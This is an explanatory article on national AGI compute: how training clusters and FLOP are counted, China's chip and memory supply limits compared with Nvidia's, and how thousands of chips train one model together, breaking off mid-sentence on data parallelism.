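# Computing infrastructure for national AGI research: chips, clusters and access

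## What a training cluster is and how its size is counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though laboratories and governments define it differently. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build, but the strongest models so far have come from larger and larger groups of specialised chips wired to act as one machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. A government that wants AGI therefore has to decide early whether to build such machines, buy time on them or back the companies that own them.

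### Training, chips and clusters

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets those numbers. In outline, software trains a language model by splitting a large body of text into tokens (short pieces, often a word or part of one), running a batch of them through the model, and comparing the model's prediction for each next token with the token that followed. It then calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, makes those small adjustments, and moves on to the next batch.

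Each step in training is simple, but a large model requires an enormous number of calculations. In the simplest design, every parameter is used in the calculations for every token, and a large model may have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens. The unit for this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. News reports tend to write "flops" for both.

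Most of the arithmetic in training an AI model consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor built to do that fast. To identify AI chips, Pilz and colleagues look for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, support for short number formats, and very fast memory, usually the stacked kind called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend do the same job.

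Manufacturers commonly mount eight H100s in a server, which draws about 10.2 kilowatts according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Operators stack servers in racks, connect the racks with switches and cables, and house them in a data centre that supplies electricity and removes heat. The servers form a cluster if the network lets their chips work on one job. A building full of AI chips is not always a cluster, because the chips may serve thousands of unrelated customers over links too slow for joint training.

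The boundary of a cluster is partly a matter of convention, and claims about "the largest cluster in the world" depend on which convention is used. Pilz and colleagues considered counting chips in a single building, on a single campus, within a few miles, or with no limit on distance. They chose the campus, but noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across several campuses.

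### Three forms of national project

A national AGI project is a programme that a government funds, directs or sponsors to develop general AI, whether it owns the machines or relies on companies. It can take three forms.

The state can own the cluster, as it does with most of the well-known scientific supercomputers. It can sponsor a private build, in which a company owns and runs the cluster while the government contributes money, land, electricity or a promise to buy computing time. Or it can pool chips that companies hold separately and use them for one goal. Berg and Ho describe this last form as an "AI Manhattan Project", in which the US government starts the project, private computing resources are combined under it, and spending reaches a share of national income like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security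 Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme of this kind, with AGI as its stated goal, its top recommendation.

Some arrangements have elements of both state ownership and sponsorship, such as the chip company AMD's $1 billion deal with the US Department of Energy. AMD is developing two machines under the deal, including Lux, which Roach (2026) describes in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*.

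The choice of form matters because a government that relies only on machines it owns is limited to the public sector's small share of computing power. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the public sector's fell below 20%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the shift toward companies is hard to doubt.

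### Counting the work in a training run

One equation does most of the work in this subject:

**training work (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

A chip's peak speed is the speed its manufacturer advertises. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful training arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

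A cluster of 7,000 H100s could match the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, in about 100 days. Each H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 35% utilisation, the cluster delivers 7,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 2.45 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI used older chips for the actual run. A single H100 working constantly at its peak rate would need more than 600 years to do the same computation. Based on the server figure above, the 7,000 chips would need about 9 megawatts before cooling.

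The same quantity can come from the other end, from the model instead of the machine. The rule of thumb is that

**training work ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4, which gives the factor of 6. A hypothetical model with 350 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 3.5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the total for the cluster in the example. Engineers usually find utilisation by dividing the FLOP calculated from the model by the FLOP the chips could have done at peak in the time training took.

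These sums have legal weight in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training work passes 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. GPT-4 would be at about twice that threshold. The Commission's own guidelines, as quoted in *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025), state only that training work is proportional to parameters times examples.

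The rule of six omits the comparisons that a language model makes between tokens, which require a lot of computation when the text is long. It also overstates the work for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, unless only those active parameters are counted. Finally, it omits the work that chips repeat to save memory or recover from a failure.

The larger omission is the computation outside the main run. Developers first test many designs in smaller runs. They also have models write training text, or practise on problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Each token a model writes takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and discarded attempts aren't counted as training tokens. Erben and colleagues warn that such methods, along with models that use more computation when answering, have weakened the link between the main run and what a model can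 do. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission wants developers to include synthetic data and fine-tuning in their totals. Estimates for single models made before about 2024 are probably less affected by this omission than later ones.

### Number formats, and why published speeds disagree

A speed in FLOP/s means little unless the length of the numbers is also given. Computers store each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Pilz and colleagues compare the choice of length to writing the same sum as "$15,228,349,053.84" or "$15 billion". Shorter numbers are often precise enough, and they need less memory and circuitry. Halving the length typically doubles a chip's speed,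 and the gain can be much larger on chips built for AI.

Weather models and simulations of nuclear explosions need long number formats because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Training can use shorter ones because each adjustment to the model is already approximate. Developers mostly trained in 32 bits until the 2010s and moved to 16 bits late in that decade. By 2025 they were shifting towards 8 bits, and some work with finished models used 4-bit formats.

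A machine's peak speed depends on the number format it computes with. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has a theoretical peak of 2.7 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) with 64-bit numbers, 5.4 with 32-bit and 11 with 16-bit, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). With 8-bit whole numbers the figure is 40.2, about fifteen times the 64-bit figure. An "exaflop" total announced without a format could refer to any of these.

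Forecasts also depend on the numerical precision they assume. Berg and Ho's spending-based estimate of what a US national project could train includes a factor of two for using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, so the estimate would be half as large without that assumption. Manufacturers' "sparse" speeds can also mislead, because they count operations that a chip can skip if enough of the numbers are zero. Pilz and colleagues use non-sparse figures, which is the right choice for training.

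### H100-equivalents

To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in the same number format. An H100 has a peak speed of about a thousandth of an exaflop/s in 16-bit format, so one 16-bit exaflop/s is about 1,000 H100e. LineShine is equivalent to around 11,000 H100s.

The unit compares only peak arithmetic speed, and its clearest omission is memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed, yet Pilz and colleagues note that it matches the H100 on some inference work (running a finished model for users) because its memory supplies data so quickly. An H20 would count as 0.14 H100e, which is fair for training but badly misleading for a service with many users.

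Software can make a count based on theoretical speed overstate a chip's usefulness. AMD's MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but the analysts SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training. Pilz and colleagues suspect that Chinese chips fall short of their theoretical speeds for similar reasons. The count also leaves out the network. A cluster of 10,000 H100e will train a model slowly if its network is poor, and may not be able to train it at all if the chips are scattered over fifty sites. A poor network is the cheapest of these problems to fix. New networking for an existing cluster usually costs 10–20% of the total, according to an estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues.

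### The TOP500 list of November 2026

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of computers, has appeared twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines by their measured speed in solving a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, a test called High Performance Linpack. For LineShine, the set had about 37.6 million equations.

The organisers of the TOP500 list said that growth had moved to "AI factories", and in their edition of 16 November 2026 the building of large computers appears to have nearly stalled. LineShine kept first place with 2.198 exaflop/s, and the top ten had not changed since June. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems, by a wide margin the fewest ever. A Chinese news report on the list, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), puts the combined speed of all 500 machines at 19.57 exaflop/s, up 4.4% in six months. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's installed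 AI computing exceeds 15 million H100e, with the amount added each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the 64-bit test. LineShine has no separate AI chips. Each of its processors reaches 60 trillion operations per second in 64 bits, close to an H100, but only 241 trillion in 16 bits, about a quarter of an H100. LineShine came fourth in the June results of a companion test that allows shorter formats (TOP500, 2026). The number format also changes the comparison between two older machines, Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku. Their Linpack scores are similar, but Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's 8-bit performance at almost seven times Fugaku's.

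According to the training equation, top-ranked LineShine could in principle repeat a run of GPT-4's size in about nine weeks at 35% utilisation. Berg and Ho estimate that Grok 3, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size would take LineShine more than three years. xAI's Colossus cluster had about eighteen times LineShine's 16-bit peak by March 2025.

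The other problem is that submission is voluntary. A Linpack run ties up a machine that could be earning money, and companies would rather not tell competitors how large their clusters are. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions, according to Pilz and colleagues. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several machines of LineShine's class that it had not entered. LineShine was an exception when it joined the list in June 2026, and The Express Tribune (2026) reported experts' view that its entry reflected Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's place in the AI race.

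National counts drawn from the TOP500 list have the same limitations. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the United States 163 systems and China 18, which puts China seventh. Pilz and colleagues ranked China second in AI supercomputing, with about 15% of the performance in their data.

### National totals

Some governments publish a single figure for the whole country. China's industry ministry reports "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity for AI, which 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, put at 2,592 exaflop/s at the end of September 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the TOP500 total, though it is some 130 times as large. The TOP500 total is the sum of measured 64-bit speeds of single machines, while the ministry's figure covers AI computing across the entire country, almost certainly in 16 bits.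 The September report doesn't give the number format, but 周 and 唐 (2026), in the June report *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, label the 2,185 exaflop/s as 16-bit, and CGTN (2026) does the same for the 1,880 reached in March.

Even China's own totals are inconsistent over time. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports a ministry figure of 90 exaflop/s of intelligent computing for the end of 2024, while *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives 788 exaflop/s for June 2025. A change in number format or in what the ministry counts is a much more likely explanation than a ninefold expansion in six months. The figures do look consistent from June 2025 onward, since working back from the June 2026 total using its reported 177% annual growth gives almost exactly 788. There is a similar discrepancy in an older Chinese computing index published in English by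 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The index gives national totals for 2021 of 140 exaflop/s, counted from data centres and other infrastructure, and 202 exaflop/s, counted from computing devices.

If the September figure is for 16-bit precision, it converts to about 2.6 million H100e, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's world estimate. This comparison is better than any with the TOP500, but it is still loose because the ministry and Epoch AI may not have counted the same chips. The 2.6 million H100e are spread over many sites and owners, and the ministry's total does not show the size of any one machine or how much of this capacity could be used for a single training run.

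## Where the chips come from and what limits their supply

A country's computing power can grow only as fast as the country can obtain finished AI chips. Engineers design a chip, a factory prints the logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), a memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a packaging plant joins the memory and logic, and an assembler builds the finished chip into a server. Only a handful of firms can make logic dies, produce HBM or package the two together at the highest level, so governments that control access to those firms have great power over everyone else's supply.

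### From design to server

Of the stages in producing AI chips, design has the most competitors. Nvidia, AMD and Google design them in the United States, and Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba in China. But designers also need a factory that can make their chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes Biren's BR100, allegedly the fastest AI chip on the market when it came out in 2022. The chip was never made in large numbers because export restrictions cut Biren off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips.

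A factory makes a logic die by using lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the advanced machines. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the newest ones. Without these machines, a factory can still make chips, but the transistors are larger and more of the chips fail. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's reported yield, the share of chips that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same generation of process.

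HBM is a stack of eight or twelve ordinary memory (DRAM) dies with wires running vertically through them. Its generations run from HBM2E through HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4. South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung, also South Korean, had 33%, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). China's largest memory maker, CXMT, ranks fourth in the world in DRAM but has only begun to make HBM. A chip designer without HBM can use slower memory, store its logic dies until it gets HBM, or buy HBM from smugglers, and Huawei appears to have done all three.

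The packaging plant mounts logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper wires. These short, dense connections move data far faster than a circuit board could. The interposer also lets designers combine several dies, which helps because a single die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two dies of nearly that size to eight stacks of HBM. TSMC both makes the logic dies and packages them for Nvidia, so trouble at TSMC could stop both steps. China is better placed in packaging than in logic or memory. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience packaging other companies' chips, according to Epoch AI.

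Server assembly is the easiest step to replace. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of it, and other companies could take over their orders, though perhaps with delays. Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with the 72-chip racks of its Blackwell generation.

### Why yield falls as dies grow

Every wafer leaves the factory with some defects, and one defect in the wrong place can ruin a die. A larger die covers more of the wafer, so it is more likely to include one. If defects land at random, the share of dies with none is

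**yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)**

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip that measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these chips work, the factory leaves about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work. A wafer also holds nearly six times as many of the phone chips, so it would produce over thirty times as many working phone chips as working large ones. Real yields for large AI chips are usually better than this calculation suggests, because designers build in spare circuits and switch off damaged ones.

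The formula helps explain why Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has less arithmetic power than its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller die would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, and each wafer would give more than three times as many good dies.

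Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely motive, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts nearly three million Ascend dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024. McGuire thinks the weaker 950 may be a sign that SMIC was struggling to replace those dies.

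### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia is the most detailed public attempt to measure the effect of these limits. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is far wider, about 880,000 H100e against 23 million, because the average Nvidia chip has nearly seven times the peak speed. Huawei's output in computing power is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favorable extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

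Huawei's production figures are not public, so Epoch AI estimated production from the supply of memory. It matched each source of memory to a chip that could use it and estimated how many chips that source could support.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in late 2024 |
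| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The two versions of the 950 share the same logic dies but differ in memory. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second between memory and processor, enough for the arithmetic-heavy stage in which a trained model reads a prompt. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second, and Huawei intends it for training and for writing answers, where the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. The 950PR, which makes up half of the chips in the estimate, is therefore poorly suited to training.

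Epoch AI's total is close to what the chips' peak speeds imply. An Ascend 950 has about half an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 1.07 million 950s count for about 540,000 H100e. A 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 910Cs count for about 330,000. Huawei's weaker software probably widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found in its own tests that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance.

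The stockpile figure depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI starts with 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of memory that Chinese firms bought before American controls took effect, and assigns 80% of them to Huawei, or about 166 million gigabytes. The Ascend chips made since then would have used about 122 million gigabytes, allowing for failures in packaging. The rest would supply 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory that Huawei used in 2025 would have left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

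Smuggling is the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI assumed that two Samsung distributors' revenue above its usual level came from selling restricted memory, then converted that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each. Street prices have since risen far higher. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000 for one unit of HBM3E, or more than $100 per gigabyte for stacks of the usual size. If the distributors also charged more than $15, the same revenue would mean less memory. The overall estimate hardly depends on smuggled memory, though, since the 80,000 chips with memory smuggled in 2026 add only about 40,000 H100e.

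Estimates of the number of Ascend chips for 2025 ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 to Epoch AI's 800,000. McGuire had earlier used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate at the time, so observers may well have underrated Huawei before. For 2026 McGuire considered both one million and two million chips, which put Huawei's output at less than 3% and roughly 4–5% of Nvidia's, respectively. Huawei is therefore far behind, even though the number of chips is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

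### Why memory binds first and chip speed later

Huawei has not had enough memory to turn all its logic dies into finished chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the company could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of HBM. Epoch AI's count of finished chips is much higher, but Epoch also identifies memory as the limit.

CXMT has ample factory capacity but uses little of it for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect the company to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly as many as Micron. They estimate that it assigned only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Much of the delay is due to the profits CXMT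 makes from ordinary memory, which yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. With nearly all its sales in ordinary memory, the company earned an operating margin of about 70% in early 2026. Its share prospectus does not mention HBM, but Wang and colleagues assume that the Chinese government will push it to make more.

Stacking is the harder technical problem because each added layer can crack, warp or bond badly. If each layer survived 96% of the time, 72% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 61% of twelve-layer ones. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 with a yield of 35% for the memory dies and 70% for the later steps, or about 25% overall. According to Popa, Reuters later reported a yield of 20–30% for CXMT's HBM3E, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

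By autumn 2026 the memory shortage was affecting Huawei's customers. According to a report in The Information, recounted by Stan, Huawei told some of them that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some to find the memory themselves. Export rules bar both Korean companies from selling this memory to China. Smugglers bring some in on decoy processors, but many memory stacks crack or warp when workshops heat the packages to remove them. In September Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

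In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese-made HBM, to produce the equivalent of around 1 million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

That gap is Nvidia's advantage in memory supply multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it pairs 2.7 times as much computing power with each gigabyte, so the gap is nearly 200 times. By 2028 Chinese production cuts the difference in HBM to 11 times, but Nvidia then pairs about 9 times as much computing power with each gigabyte, so the gap is still around 100 times.

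The forecast for 2028 is sensitive to how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will carry. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. The model calculates Nvidia's output from its memory supply, so more memory per chip would mean fewer chips and a smaller gap.

### Why SMIC cannot print denser chips

A chip's speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit into a given area. Manufacturers label their processes with sizes such as "7 nm". A smaller number means a denser process, though the labels no longer match the size of any part of the transistor. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million.

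The difference comes mainly from lithography. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is short enough to draw very fine lines in one exposure. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses older ones with longer wavelengths, which need several exposures for the finest layers. This takes longer, costs more and gives more chances for error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5 nm process this decade, and Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machines to arrive only after 2030. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, which would preserve its twofold lead in density.

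### Huawei's roadmap to 2031

Huawei's plans already allow for this handicap. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) told an audience in Shanghai that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time" and that AGI would still need a massive amount of computing power. To compensate, Huawei planned to release a faster chip each year and connect more chips in each system. The table gives the main specifications, with speed in petaflop/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s).

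| Chip | Release | Peak speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.75 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 (8-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2 (8-bit) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 4 (8-bit) | – | 14.4 TB/s |

Huawei has kept to its schedule so far. The first cluster of 950DTs started work in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei has also moved the training version of the 960 forward from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It is unclear whether Huawei can get enough memory for that chip.

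Huawei plans to make its Ascend 970 four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Packages with more dies are more likely to fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and the dies inside them are denser. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip, measured in 4-bit arithmetic, to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. The 970 would be the first Ascend to come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 came out.

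For the 2030s, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another. The transistors stay the same size, but nearly twice as many can fit in each square millimetre of chip area, and some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the die. Huawei (2026) announced that its Kirin phone chips would use the technique first, in autumn 2026, and that its high-end chips would reach a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

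Huawei reports that folding raised the Kirin's density by 54%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. It also reports a 41% cut in power and a 13% increase in clock speed, but the chip can't do both at once because the power saving comes from running it more slowly. The plan for 2031 requires about 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Two layers of SMIC's current transistors could hold roughly 310 million, so Huawei will probably need a third layer or a denser circuit layout.

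Folding an AI chip is much harder than folding a phone chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and the stack must shed all of that power as heat. A stack also works only if both layers work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, half of the two-layer phone chips would be good, but fewer than 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would be. The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows* names design software as another hurdle, and TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* dismisses the idea as largely old engineering under a new name.

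China has experience with the bonding method and can still import most of the bonding machines. But the first folded Ascend chip, the 990, is not due until 2030, whereas Nvidia will reportedly stack logic on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process in 2028.

### The case for a smaller gap

A national programme needs enough working chips in one place, but it doesn't need to match Nvidia's sales, so the 4% figure may understate how close Huawei is to meeting that need. If China put every 910C and 950DT in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate into a single cluster and ran it at 35% utilisation, it could repeat a training run the size of Grok 3's in about four weeks. In practice many customers share those chips, and Huawei's software may not reach 35% utilisation, but the number of chips is still large.

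Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds up to 8,192. Xu claimed the SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system then planned for late 2026. The best test would be the utilisation of a large training run on a full SuperPoD. Huawei could also publish the system's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half can send data to the other. Linking chips doesn't increase their supply, though, and the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

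Huawei's lower prices also narrow the gap. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar, which is half its lead per chip. The two chips tie in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for much inference work. Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's older 910B matched Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit speed per dollar.

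The Chinese developer MiniMax says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second on each Huawei Ascend 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). Because the models differ, this is weak evidence about the chips. A better comparison would run the same model on both chips and count the full cost, including electricity. Electricity should favour Huawei, since McGuire accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in generation. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running inefficient chips, but it can't relieve a shortage of them.

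Faster growth in Chinese memory production would change the totals more. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that CXMT would switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice the end-of-year figure in Epoch AI's model. By August, CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Huawei is also working on its own design. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in February the company's researchers will present a memory stack with a connection twice as wide as HBM4's.

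Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM could also differ from Epoch AI's estimate, which depends on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's wafer figure only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Even so, doubling the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would add only about 120,000 H100e in 2026, raising Huawei's output from 3.8% to 4.4% of Nvidia's. The effect could be much larger by 2030. Epoch AI projects that Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100e that year in an optimistic scenario with 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. That would still be no more than 18% of its estimate of Nvidia's output in 2028.

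According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* had warned in January that the assembly steps might limit supply even if the memory dies were good. Planned wafer output is therefore a poor guide to supply while most of the output fails. The number of good stacks made per month would be a much better guide, and teardowns of the 950DT and 960DT could show who made their memory. An Ascend 960 is equivalent to about one H100, and Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese memory alone will not support 1 million H100e a year until 2028. If a million 960s were made with Chinese HBM in 2027, that forecast would have been too low.

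## How thousands of chips train one model together

Finished chips add to a country's training capacity only if they can work on the same model at once. The main difficulties are moving results between them fast enough and keeping the run going while hardware breaks every few hours or even minutes.

### One training step

A training run repeats one short cycle, called a step. Each chip reads its share of the batch, runs it forward through the model's layers and works backwards through them to calculate a gradient, the list of adjustments to the parameters. The chips exchange their gradients and add them up, so every chip has the same total. A program called the optimiser then uses the total to update the parameters.

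*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s. A training step covered 16 million tokens, and each chip sustained about 400 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10¹² FLOP/s). By the rule of six, a step needed about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the chips could do in about six seconds.

Large runs are usually synchronous, meaning no chip starts a new step until all have finished the previous one, so one slow chip can hold up thousands. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat affected the chips' clock speeds.

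### Why the model has to be split

A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter takes two bytes in 16-bit format and its gradient another two. The optimiser needs 12 more, for a precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages based on past gradients. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the optimiser takes six times as much memory as the parameters.

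A model with a trillion parameters therefore has about 16 terabytes of training state. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the state fills at least 200 of them, before counting activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. Developers can move some of the optimiser's data to the server's ordinary memory. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that does this. Fetching the data back takes a chip about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte.

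Two hundred H100s could hold a GPT-4-sized model, but they would take nearly ten years to finish the training run that 7,000 complete in about 100 days. Developers therefore split the model over enough chips to hold it, then run many copies in parallel.

### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism is the use of many copies. Each copy, or replica, trains on a different part of the batch, and the replicas then add up their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. In the ring method, each of N chips cuts its gradient into N portions and passes one at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. After N − 1 transfers each chip holds the finished total for one portion. Another N − 1 transfers carry the finished portions round the ring. Each transfer moves 1/N of the gradient, so

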